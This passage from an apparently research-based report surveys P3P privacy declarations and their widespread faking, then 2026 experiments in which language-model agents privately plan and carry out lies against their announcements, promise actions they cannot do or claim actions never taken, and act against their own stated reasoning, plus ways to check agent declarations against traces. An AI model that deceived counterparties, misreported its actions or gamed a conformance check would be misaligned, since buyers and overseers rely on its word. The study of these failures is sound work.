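Cranor, Langheinrich and Marchiori (2002), in *A P3P Preference Exchange Language 1.0 (APPEL1.0)*, designed a language for the user's side of the comparison. Preferences in APPEL are an ordered list of rules. Each rule has a pattern to look for in a policy and one of three behaviours: `request` the page as normal, make a `limited` request that leaves out inessential information, or `block` the page. The software works down the list, and the first rule that matches decides. A cautious user might have two rules:

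1. If the policy has a statement whose only purpose is `current` (completing the transaction the user asked for), request the page.
2. Otherwise, block it.

The laptop shop's statement lists telemarketing as a second purpose, so the first rule doesn't match and the browser blocks the page. But if the shop splits the statement in two, one for completing the order and one for telemarketing, both about the same phone number, the first rule matches one of them and the browser requests the page, although the shop's practice hasn't changed. *Future work proposal P3P*, a proposal for improving APPEL, calls for a language without this ambiguity, and *An XPath-based Preference Language for P3P* also criticises how APPEL interacts with P3P policies.

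The user can avoid the trap by listing what she objects to, with a first rule that blocks any policy declaring telemarketing. That rule won't block a shop that telephones its customers but leaves telemarketing out of its policy. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) explains that P3P declarations are positive, meaning that sites list what they do and not what they don't do. Leaving a practice out of a policy therefore counts as denying it.

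APPEL never got beyond a working draft, and most people encountered P3P through a browser setting. Internet Explorer 6, which Microsoft released in 2001, handled cookies according to their compact policies. Users could choose among six levels of strictness, but most kept the default. At that level, a cookie was unsatisfactory if the site used it to collect personally identifiable information without offering a choice. The browser rejected unsatisfactory cookies from third parties, such as advertisers on the page, and any third-party cookie without a compact policy. It deleted unsatisfactory cookies set by the visited site at the end of the session.

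A rejected cookie could break a login or stop an advertiser from recognising a visitor. Sites therefore had a strong reason to publish a compact policy, but much less reason to make sure it was accurate.

### Thousands of copied policies

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined what sites published under this pressure. Its 55,636 addresses came mostly from the cache of a privacy search engine. The rest came from lists of the 100 most visited sites, 3,417 sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 a crawler collected compact policies from 33,139 sites.

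An outsider can't easily tell whether a policy is accurate, so the researchers wrote scripts to find policies that broke the standard's rules or contradicted themselves.

| Fault | Example | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid codes | AMZN, which is not in the vocabulary | 11.6% |
| Missing codes | No retention period | 19.3% |
| Conflicting codes | Analysis of individuals, with no data that could identify them | 12.0% for this conflict, the most common |

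At least one fault appeared in 11,176 policies (33.7 percent). Large hosts inflate this figure, since tripod.com alone accounted for 2,575 of the faulty policies. The share is 23.7 percent when counted by domain. Prominent sites did no better. Of the 48 compact policies among the 100 most visited sites, 21 had faults, as did 134 of the 391 among sites with a TRUSTe seal.

These faults made almost no difference to whether Internet Explorer accepted a policy. The browser checked only for combinations of codes that made a cookie unsatisfactory, and ignored unknown codes and missing ones. It would have accepted 97.6 percent of the faulty policies, all but 263, and 99.5 percent of the rest. It accepted AMZN, which was Amazon's entire policy, and DSP LAW, which was Facebook's and covered only the handling of disputes. Facebook's policy had been HONK in 2009. Google later sent the sentence "This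 is not a P3P policy!", which also passed the filter, according to http.dev's *P3P*, a reference page on the header.

Many administrators copied their policies. Microsoft's support site recommended CAO PSA OUR to developers whose cookies disappeared when one page was embedded in another. The string is invalid because it has no retention period or category of data. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times, in nearly a quarter of the faulty policies. A post on the O'Reilly blog recommended the eleven codes in the earlier table as a way for a cookie to "survive any privacy setting". That string appeared 4,360 times, and the scripts did not flag it because it is well formed.

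The researchers therefore looked for the ordinary privacy policies of 30 sites that used the O'Reilly string. They found none at 15 of the sites. Five others had policies that didn't mention cookies, and the policies at the remaining ten didn't match the codes.

The figure of one third measures malformed declarations rather than false ones. It includes harmless slips, such as OPT for OTP, and leaves out well-formed copies. Adding the O'Reilly copies brings the total to 15,536, or 47 percent of the sample, but this would still exclude a false declaration written carefully enough to be well formed.

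Leon and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter without considering accuracy. The copies of Microsoft's string support this for about a quarter of the faulty policies. The motive behind the others is harder to establish, but a sign that it was similar is that only 9.9 percent of the sites with faulty compact policies also published the full policy that the standard required, compared with 26.9 percent of the sites with faultless ones.

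### Why W3C retired P3P

Microsoft's browsers were the only major ones that kept supporting P3P, so most sites only had to satisfy Microsoft's filter, which was easy to bypass. Cranor and colleagues report that the working group published version 1.1 as a note rather than a standard because it lacked support from implementers.

Sites also ran little risk by lying in their policies. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. The US Federal Trade Commission had the power to act against deceptive policies, but by the time of the 2010 study it had never done so against a machine-readable one. The standard had no technical means of making a site follow its policy and left enforcement to the law and self-regulation. TRUSTe's record suggests that it didn't check compact policies before awarding its seal.

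The vocabulary was hard to apply even for people who meant to be honest. Leon and colleagues cite an earlier study that found syntax errors in 73 percent of 14,720 full policies. In their own sample, some sites declared they held no identifying information but also listed email addresses, perhaps because the administrators didn't realise that an email address identifies someone. The sample policy in the APPEL draft seems to contain a similar mistake, since it declares no identified data but lists the visitor's home details as optional.

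In April 2017 McCathie Nevile (2017), who worked on standards at the Russian company Yandex, asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group to consider marking P3P and several other specifications obsolete. Nottingham (2017) agreed and added that many sites still sent the P3P header, "wasting bits, and often lying in the process". W3C retired P3P on 30 August 2018.

### Privacy labels in app stores

The idea returned in another form when Apple introduced privacy labels for apps in 2020. Google followed in 2022. In both stores, developers declare what data their apps collect. Since May 2024, Apple has also required a privacy manifest, a machine-readable file that helps automated tools check an app during review.

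In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) compared such declarations with behaviour in 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. The headset doesn't let other software operate it, so they built a device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard. The device explored each app for 20 minutes while they recorded the network traffic, and they then checked the traffic against the app's privacy policy, label and manifest. They found at least one violation in 188 apps, or 58 percent, and more than 60 percent of the traffic flows were not properly disclosed. In a trial on 50 apps, the system caught 151 of the 157 violations found by hand.

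The 58 percent figure isn't comparable with the third of P3P policies that had faults, because it counts mismatches with observed behaviour and an app fails if any one of three documents is wrong. Comparing documents with behaviour is closer to what a user wants to know, although network traffic can't show how long the recipient keeps the data.

Much of this misstatement is probably accidental. Most of the undisclosed flows came from software development kits, ready-made components that developers add for purposes such as advertising, and a developer may not know everything a kit sends. Developers can also misunderstand the terms on the labels, and *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) describes research in which they often did so when filling in Apple's. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a survey of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores, which found that 60 percent had inconsistent labels, though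 an app can behave differently on the two systems.

### What carries over to agents

The party that writes an agent's declaration benefits when a program accepts it, and this same feature did P3P the most damage. An empty Alignment Card could pass Mnemom's handshake much as AMZN passed Internet Explorer. A broker can prevent this by rejecting files with unknown or missing entries, which would have stopped AMZN and CAO PSA OUR but not the O'Reilly string. A language model would presumably interpret "This is not a P3P policy!" correctly, but it couldn't detect from eleven valid codes that the site's practice was different.

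Copying is a risk for agent declarations too, since an operator in a hurry may leave the Alignment Card's three sample values unchanged. Operators also depend on other companies' models and tools, much as app developers depend on software development kits, so they can misdescribe an agent because they don't know what one of its parts does.

Sites adopted compact policies largely because Microsoft's browser penalised sites without one, but this also encouraged them to publish whatever policy would avoid the penalty. A broker that turns away agents without declarations can likewise expect many declarations of doubtful quality, while one that accepts such agents may get very few declarations.

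A website's data practices, though, are narrower and more stable than an agent's goals. P3P's designers could describe them with a fixed vocabulary, and a site can handle every visitor's data the same way for years. The laptop-buying agent's goal lasts only until its owner has a laptop, and the next errand needs a new declaration. Goals are therefore likely to be harder to describe than data practices and to go out of date sooner. The evidence from P3P applies most directly to the parts of a harm policy that concern personal data, such as a promise not to pass on an address.

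An agent also benefits from a false declaration later than a website did under P3P. The site benefited as soon as the browser accepted its cookie, and the user rarely found out what happened next. An agent that gets an introduction through a false declaration still has to make a deal. Lies about price or delivery tend to come out before payment, so P3P is a poor guide to them. It is a better guide to what happens to a buyer's address after the sale.

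Finally, a site's operator decides what the site does with data, and ordinary code carries out that decision the same way each time. A language model may fail to follow its operator's instructions, and the history of P3P provides no estimate of how often an agent will break a declaration that its operator wrote in good faith.

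## What language-model agents do after announcing an intention

Several experiments from 2026 measured how often language models act against their own announced intentions in games and short tasks, and some also help explain why.

Suppose the laptop seller's agent tells a buyer on Tuesday, "I will hold the laptop for you until noon on Thursday." On Wednesday it sells the laptop to someone else. At least five explanations are possible.

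| Source of the gap | What happened | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A planned lie | The agent always meant to sell to whoever paid first, and wanted to keep this buyer in reserve | Repeated games with a private plan before each announcement |
| A change of mind | It meant to hold the laptop until a better offer arrived | The same games |
| Inability | It had no way to mark the laptop as reserved, so another buyer bought it through the listing | Requests for reminders and other later actions |
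| A different understanding of the words | By "hold" it meant only that it would warn this buyer before selling | Games that mix models from different companies |
| Reasoning that does not govern the action | It worked out that it should refuse the second buyer, then accepted the offer anyway | Poker, with reasoning, decision and action recorded separately |

The buyer loses the laptop in all five cases, but the remedies differ. A penalty for broken promises may deter a planned lie, and a shorter deadline gives an agent less time to change its mind. Neither helps an agent that cannot reserve anything.

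### A plan, an announcement and an action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, designed games that can separate planned lies from changes of mind. They used three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, in groups of five agents. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
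2. The agents announce their actions in a fixed order, and each sees the announcements before its own.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and chooses its action.

The agents then see what everyone did and rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They get their own ratings back when they plan the next round. Each trial lasts ten rounds, and each combination of game and model has 20 trials. When all five agents use the same model, this gives 1,000 observations of that model in each game.

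An agent breaks its announcement if its action differs from what it announced. If its private plan also differed from the announcement, the breach counts as planned. If the plan matched the announcement, the agent changed its mind.

The table shows how often agents in these single-model groups broke their announcements. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaches that were already in the agent's private plan.

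| Game | Choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish when all five split the bill | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar | Go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go, or stay at home | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish from a lake that collapses if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
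| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer, or hope that someone else does | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | Choose an effort from 0 to 5 when the reward depends on the lowest effort | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Over all 18 combinations, agents broke 49 percent of their announcements, and about four fifths of the breaches were already in the private plan.

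Parts of the paper's summary don't match these detailed results. The introduction gives a planned share above 96 percent for GPT-5.2 in El Farol, but the detailed figure is 32 percent. The paper also reports that a single model ranges from 0 to 98.6 percent across games, but those figures are Claude's lowest rate and Llama's highest. The widest range for one model is Llama's, from 10.1 to 98.6 percent.

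Almost nine in ten changes of mind occurred in El Farol, the Tragedy of the Commons and the Volunteer's Dilemma. In these games, hearing the others' announcements often gives an agent a new reason to do something else. For example, an agent that planned to volunteer no longer needs to if someone else has offered. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, nearly all the breaches were planned. The most profitable choice in these two games is the same whatever the others do, so the announcements give an agent less reason to reconsider.

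In 22 percent of its El Farol rounds, Claude announced an action other than the one it had planned but then did what it had announced, so the planned lie turned out to be true.

The private plan is also only text that the model writes, so Shi and colleagues describe the planned share as self-reported. Their instructions may have raised that share. In the planning prompt, they ask the agent separately what it will do and what it will say, promise that no other player will see the answers, and tell it to maximise its outcome. A model could easily take this as a hint that the two answers need not match.

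### What a deviation rate leaves out

GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick broke nearly all their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but behaved in opposite ways. In this game, five diners split the bill equally. The cheap dish is worth 5 dollars to a diner and costs 2, while the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 dollars more enjoyment and adds 6 dollars to the bill, of which she pays 1.20, so she gains 3.80 and each of the others loses 1.20. If all five switch, each ends up 2 dollars ahead instead of 3.

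The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, so each got 2 dollars. The Llama agents did the reverse and averaged 2.99 dollars. A broker that penalised every broken announcement would treat both groups alike, even though the Llama agents' deviation left everyone better off.

In El Farol, Llama agents broke 98.6 percent of their announcements. Round after round, all five said they would go to the bar, then stayed home. Their average payoff was almost exactly zero, the payoff for staying home.

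Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. Its average payoff stayed at 2 dollars throughout, so it kept ordering the expensive dish, but after the first round it usually announced that it would.

In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but fewer than one in ten in the last. By then the GPT agents were announcing that they would contribute almost nothing, and they contributed almost nothing. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents were contributing about two tokens each.

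A broker can still use an accurate announcement of selfish behaviour to match the agent with partners that accept such behaviour. But the broker shouldn't treat a record of honesty as evidence that an agent is pleasant to deal with.

Not every rate fell. Llama's stayed above 80 percent in nearly every round of three of the six games, and GPT-5.2's rose from 10 percent in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma to 38 percent in the sixth. A single honesty score for each model would be misleading. Claude has the lowest average rate of the three, but Llama kept its word far more often than Claude in the Tragedy of the Commons, as did GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

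### Binding for one model, cheap talk for another

The mixed groups provide some evidence on whether models understand the words differently. In the Diner's Dilemma, a Llama agent that announced first in a group with four GPT agents averaged $0.82 a round, while the others averaged $2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 and the others averaged $2.62. Both gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

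Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to Llama treating the other agents' announcements as binding and adjusting its own order to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced last, earning 0.23 among GPT agents and losing 0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues take this result as support, since an agent that treats announcements as binding loses more when it receives more of them.

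The detailed results only partly fit this explanation. All five diners pay the same share of the bill, so an expensive order is worth exactly 5 dollars more than a cheap one in every round. An average gap of 2.60 dollars therefore means Llama ordered the expensive dish 52 percentage points less often than the Claude agents. Together with the payoffs, this implies the Claude agents ordered it practically every time and Llama about half the time. The GPT agents also ordered it practically every time, and Llama ordered it in about seven rounds out of ten when playing with them.

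But the Claude agents in that group deceived the others only 14 percent of the time. They usually said they would order the expensive dish and then did. Misplaced trust therefore can't easily explain why Llama lost the most to a Claude majority. That explanation fits the GPT agents better, because they deceived the others 79 percent of the time.

Llama may simply prefer the cheap dish, which it ordered almost every time in all-Llama groups. It also broke its own announcements about half the time in these mixed groups, so it can hardly have treated them as binding. With two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the result reverses, and the Llama agents average 4.38 dollars, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. The paper doesn't explain this reversal.

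Shi and colleagues suggest that future work isolate the effect of different understandings by telling all the agents, in the same words, whether an announcement is binding, and checking whether the gaps disappear. Until that is done, the mixed groups mainly show that an agent's results among copies of itself poorly predict its results in a mixed group. Llama earned 2.99 dollars a round among copies of itself and as little as nothing in mixed groups.

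### Announcements the model did not write

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on single rounds of the same six games. Here the experimenters chose the announcements. Each model received the rules, a line such as "You publicly announced: CHEAP", and a count of what the others had announced. It then chose an action and gave a brief reason. The experiment covered every combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five.

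| Model | Announcements broken |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% |

The average is 56.6 percent. To see who benefits from the breaches, Shi and colleagues sorted them by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming everyone else does what they announced. They then counted how often models made each kind of breach when the situation allowed it.

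| Kind of breach | Example | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win: the agent gains and the group does not lose | Not volunteering after all, when someone else has also offered | 72.9% |
| Selfish: the agent gains and the group loses | Announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one | 38.4% |
| Altruistic: the agent does not gain, but the group does | Announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one | 27.7% |
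| Sabotaging: neither gains | Catching more fish than announced, so that the lake collapses | 19.3% |

Models were thus about half as likely to take a profitable deviation when it hurt the group as when it didn't. But this difference may partly reflect the games, since the two rates come largely from different ones. The Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods offer no win-win deviations, and the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol offer no selfish ones.

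The overall rate also depends on how the experimenters assigned the announcements. They assigned each possible announcement equally often, so an agent that always ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three with six options. The average is 66.7 percent, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate. Most of the other models have somewhat lower rates, so their announcements did influence them, but usually not much.

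Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning that models gave in 20,428 breaches for signs that they knew they were breaking their word. For most models, the majority of breaches scored low, meaning the reasoning either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that the action differed from it. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the conflict and left it out.

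The main limit of this study is that the models didn't write the announcements, so the results show how much weight a model gives to a statement someone else made in its name. They don't test planned lies or changes of mind, because the models never made a plan.

An agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it wants to keep, which casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' argument that models which break assigned announcements would probably break their own too. In Weakest Link, an assigned announcement might commit an agent to an effort of 5 when another agent has announced 0. Keeping its word would cost the agent 10 dollars and benefit nobody. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke half of its assigned announcements in this game. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote its own announcements in the repeated version, broke none, and all five agents gave full effort in every round. These are different models,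 so the comparison is only suggestive.

In one respect, an assigned announcement is closer to an intent declaration than a self-written announcement is, because an operator usually writes an agent's card and the model has to act on words it didn't choose. But in the experiment, the models were instructed to maximise their payout and had no reason to follow the announcement except consistency. An operator who wants an agent to follow its card would presumably put that in the prompt.

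### Promises that were impossible when made

Tang and colleagues tested inability to act by asking chatbots to do things later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They sent 293 requests to four small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. They varied the tools each model had.

A response failed if the agent promised something impossible, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something possible but didn't call the tool needed to do it. The table shows results for a general assistant that was not told in its prompt when it would run again.

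| Tools | Failed responses |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus memory between conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, plus tickets to a human team | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2 percent of responses contained a promise the model could not keep, and another 8.7 percent contained a claim about an action that never happened. Ministral 3 14B did worst, at nearly 60 percent, and Qwen3.5 9B did best, at about 35 percent.

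These rates depend partly on how the researchers chose and judged the requests. Just over half the requests came from templates, and these led to more failures than the requests taken from real voice-assistant commands. The automatic checker also flagged some responses that human labellers considered acceptable. Even if the checker was wrong in every such case, the failure rate with no tools would be at least 31.5 percent.

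GPT-6.1 Sol, the one frontier model in the study, failed in only 4.4 percent of its responses when it had no tools. It usually declined the request or explained how the user could set a reminder. It also judged its own responses, so this figure is less certain than the others.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Facts about the runtime.** They told the model that it runs only when the user writes. With no tools, the failure rate fell from 45.9 to 25.0 percent, but with a scheduler it stayed the same.
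- **Instructions about promises.** They told the model never to promise a later action without calling the right tool. This cut failures by 40.6 percentage points with no tools, but only by 4.4 points with a scheduler. Models with a scheduler also refused more requests they could have fulfilled.
- **A check on each reply.** They ran the checker on the finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. This cut failures by 42.5 points with no tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, and caused few extra refusals when a scheduler was available.

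Harm policies can fail in the same way. The laptop buyer's declaration commits the agent to asking its owner about any action that isn't on the declaration's lists. If the agent can't message her, or won't run again when she replies, it can't keep that commitment, even if the operator wrote it sincerely. An operator can find this out before publishing by listing the tool that each line of the declaration depends on.

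### Reasoning, decision and action in poker

An agent may also reason its way to one action and take another. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner play Texas Hold'em poker, and distinguished two forms of this mismatch. The agent might state a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or take an action that doesn't match its stated decision.

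The agents' stated decisions almost always matched their actions. When agents had to state the decision on a separate, labelled line, the mismatch rate was 0.7 percent for Haiku, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek and 1.8 percent for Flash-Lite. When a simple program looked for the decision in the free text instead, the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Flash-Lite, because the program sometimes picked out the wrong action from sentences such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". A broker that extracts an agent's intent from a free-text description could make the same error and find many mismatches between declared intent and action that do not exist.

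The poker agents' low mismatch rate is consistent with the high rates in the announcement games. The poker agents stated each decision just before acting on it, in the same reply, and their opponents didn't see the statement, so the agents had nothing to gain from saying one thing and doing another.

To test the link between reasoning and decision, Wang had agents write down four things: their chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule they were applying and their decision. The pot odds are the amount a player must pay to stay in, as a share of what the pot will then contain. The rule was:

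- Fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds.
- Raise if it is more than 0.05 above them.
- Otherwise, call, which means matching the current bet.

In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning against pot odds of 0.167. It correctly repeated the rule, which required a raise, but then called, giving the hand's "marginal strength" as the reason.

Haiku misapplied its own rule like this in about 11 percent of its decisions, and DeepSeek in 3 percent. All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious. Random arithmetic errors would have gone in both directions, so something other than the stated rule seems to have influenced the decisions. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the misapplication rate was 6.8 percent, compared with 13.9 percent in a comparison group.

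Some formats include an agent's reasoning as well as its intended action. The Intent Declaration Primitive, for example, requires both before every action. Wang's results suggest that the stated action will be a good guide to what the agent does next, at least when the agent has no reason to mislead, and that the stated reasoning will be less reliable.

Putting a rule in an agent's prompt doesn't ensure that the agent follows it either. In a separate test, Wang gave some agents a similar rule and others no guidance, then measured how often they chose the action a reference calculation recommended. Haiku chose it 54.6 percent of the time with the rule and 53.1 percent without. Flash-Lite did worse with the rule, at 49.3 percent compared with 55.9 percent without. DeepSeek scored 59.9 percent with the rule and 54.7 percent without, but the differences between its prompts were not statistically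 significant.

### Declarations with a visible record

Agents may be more careful with their declarations if others can see whether they kept earlier ones. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied this using a game in which agents compete for shared resources. Each agent builds industry and military strength, and everyone loses if the shared biosphere runs out. An agent can attack one neighbour per turn. For example, if the attacker has five military units and the neighbour has three, both lose three, and the attacker can take up to two of the neighbour's industrial units.

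In some versions, agents declare their next attack, and they may also see how well each neighbour's past actions matched its declarations. A false declaration can be useful because a neighbour that doesn't expect an attack may not arm itself.

Declarations reduced the risk of extinction, although the agents continued to attack one another. Some agents deceived their neighbours even when the prompt gave them no permission to lie. Permission made deception more common, mostly bluffs and diversions, but had less effect on direct backstabbing. Agents depleted the biosphere less when they had information about one another's reputations. Seeing the biosphere's current state reduced both depletion and lying.

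The experimenters also misled the agents by telling them that green energy would restore the biosphere when it only slowed the damage, so some of the agents' choices may reflect a false belief about the game. The effect of reputation on depletion doesn't by itself show that a record makes agents more honest.

In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, every agent saw after each round which agents had done what they announced, and this record had mixed effects. GPT and Llama agents gave one another trust scores of just over 1 out of 5 in the Diner's Dilemma and continued to act against their announcements, while Claude's announcements became much more accurate after the first round.

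Those agents couldn't leave the group or exclude anyone, so a bad reputation did them little harm. A broker can stop introducing an agent that breaks its declarations, which makes its record matter more. The experiments don't include that option, so they may underestimate the effect of a visible record in a marketplace.

### From announced actions to standing declarations

All these experiments test statements about one action or one request, usually made moments before the agent acts or fails to act. None follows an agent with a published list of goals and harm policies through weeks of work. The researchers estimate that a complete ten-round trial in the repeated games took 10 to 25 minutes.

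The games also make it unusually easy to calculate when breaking a promise would increase an agent's payoff. The agent gets the exact payoffs in the rules, along with an instruction to maximise them, and faces no penalty for a breach. A laptop seller's agent has no such list of payoffs, and its operator may have told it to be honest and may be liable if it isn't. But a seller that passes on a buyer's address is much less likely to get caught than an agent whose every move appears on a scoreboard. Breaches could therefore be rarer or more common in a real market than in the games. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

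The results also depend on which models were tested. The announcement games used models that their makers have since replaced, and the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller models in the reminder study suggests that at least one source of the gap between announcement and action can shrink considerably. Better models wouldn't necessarily tell fewer planned lies, though, because a more capable agent may be better at noticing when a lie would benefit it.

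A standing declaration can also fail in ways that can't arise in a short game. An agent may honestly intend to do something, remain able to do it, and still not act when the time comes. It might, for example, promise to delete a buyer's address 30 days after the sale and then not do so. Tang and colleagues cite two benchmarks, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, that test whether agents act on earlier intentions.

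Every action in the games has a label that either matches the announcement or doesn't, so the games also don't test whether an agent can recognise that an action, such as typing an address into the seller's delivery calculator, breaches its harm policy.

Wang describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, a marketplace run by Anthropic in which Claude agents negotiated on behalf of real people. Instructions to bargain more aggressively made little difference to the outcomes. Weaker agents got worse results, but the people they represented didn't notice. The experiment didn't test declarations, but an operator who had published "this agent bargains hard" based on the prompt would probably have been wrong, and its customers couldn't have detected the error.

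## How a declaration can be checked against behaviour

Suppose the laptop seller's agent publishes the declaration "This agent will not pass on a buyer's address." Before the buyer's agent relies on it, the buyer's agent or its broker can check who published the declaration, find out whether anyone else vouches for it, compare it with records of past conduct, or test the seller's agent.

### Signatures and credentials

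A publisher makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, whoever holds the secret key signed the text and nobody has altered it since. The buyer's agent still has to find out whose key it is.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers three levels of assurance about a seller's identity. At the basic level, the buyer's and seller's agents exchange certificates and open an encrypted connection. At the enhanced level, the buyer's agent also looks up the seller's certificate in a public log, which would show if the certificate had been secretly replaced. At the advanced level, it compares the seller's key with signed records in the domain name system. A seller that passes the advanced level almost certainly has the name it claims, but it could still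 sell every address it receives.

A name also reveals little about the software behind it. *InterSAGE*, by Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), proposes an identity card with four separately signed parts, covering the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. With this card, someone who breaks into the seller's server can't pass the agent off as another developer's work or swap in a different package. Each advertised tool has its own credential, signed by the tool's provider and valid only for the named agent. This could expose the suspended seller from the earlier example if the marketplace withdrew the credential along with the account.

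The design also limits permissions by letting the developer set the widest range, which later stages, including the operator's, can only narrow. If the agent's credentials allow messages only to the buyer and the courier, and the messaging system enforces that limit, the agent can't send the address to an advertiser. The operator still can, by copying it from the order records. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications.

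### A third party's word

An attestation is a signed statement about the agent by someone other than the seller, such as a testing firm or a marketplace. The seller's own signature provides no evidence beyond the seller's claim.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes one existing format, AgentFacts, as cryptographically verifiable statements about an agent's capabilities and permissions. The registry it proposes ties each piece of evidence to one version of an agent, so a test of version 1.2.0 doesn't count as evidence about version 1.3.0. The evidence should also identify the language model, because the company that provides the model can change it while the agent's version number stays the same. The registry also logs whether each version is active, deprecated or revoked, and publishers can add to this log but not rewrite it.

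In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest certificates about the tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive information. They advise certifying only what somebody can feasibly know, and doubt that anyone can put a useful upper bound on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. To check whether an agent leaks addresses, a tester could use a different address in each test sale and watch which ones receive advertising. But showing with 95 percent confidence that the agent leaks fewer than one address in a thousand would take about 3,000 sales without a leak.

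The buyer also has to trust the tester. Chan and colleagues point to TRUSTe, the privacy-seal company, which often didn't make the checks it claimed to. In 2014 it settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews. An agent's operator will often pay the firm that tests the agent, just as websites paid TRUSTe for its seal.

### Comparing traces with a card

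Conformance checking compares an agent's declaration with a record of its actions. In the *Agent Alignment Protocol*, each decision has a log entry, called a trace, that contains the action, the options the agent considered, its reasons, the values it applied and whether it had to refer the decision to someone else. In the sample trace, a shopping assistant recommends option A, which scores 0.85, over option B, which scores 0.72 and is flagged as sponsored content.

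The software compares each trace with the agent's Alignment Card in five ways:

1. **Bounds.** The action must be within the card's declared limits. An assistant that may only search, compare and recommend fails if it places an order.
2. **Escalation.** If the card required the agent to refer the decision, the trace must show that it did. The sample card requires this for purchases above 100.
3. **Values.** The values in the trace must match those on the card. An agent that declares `principal_benefit` can't justify a choice by `seller_revenue`.
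4. **Forbidden actions.** The action must not be on the forbidden list.
5. **Similarity.** The software scores how close the trace is in meaning to the card, from 0 to 1. If the trace passes the other checks but scores below 0.50, the software issues a warning.

The first check is sensitive to small differences in naming. Mnemom's sample card allows `recommend`, but in the sample trace the action's name is `product_recommendation` and only its type is `recommend`. The published matching rules compare names, so the sample trace would fail against the sample card. The similarity score is less sensitive to these differences, but an agent may be able to raise it by describing its actions in the card's vocabulary.

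A separate function checks a series of recent traces for drift, a gradual move away from the card. This can reveal a pattern that no single trace shows. For example, a shopping assistant may occasionally have good reasons to recommend a sponsored product, but if sponsored products rise from 5 to 40 percent of its recommendations over three months, its operator should find out why.

*Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of drift. In the first, the agent breaks a rule, for example by paying 650 dollars when its limit is 600. In the second, a required step is missing, as when the agent pays 520 dollars and the record does not show that it asked its owner first. The second form is harder to detect because the checker has to know which entries should be there.

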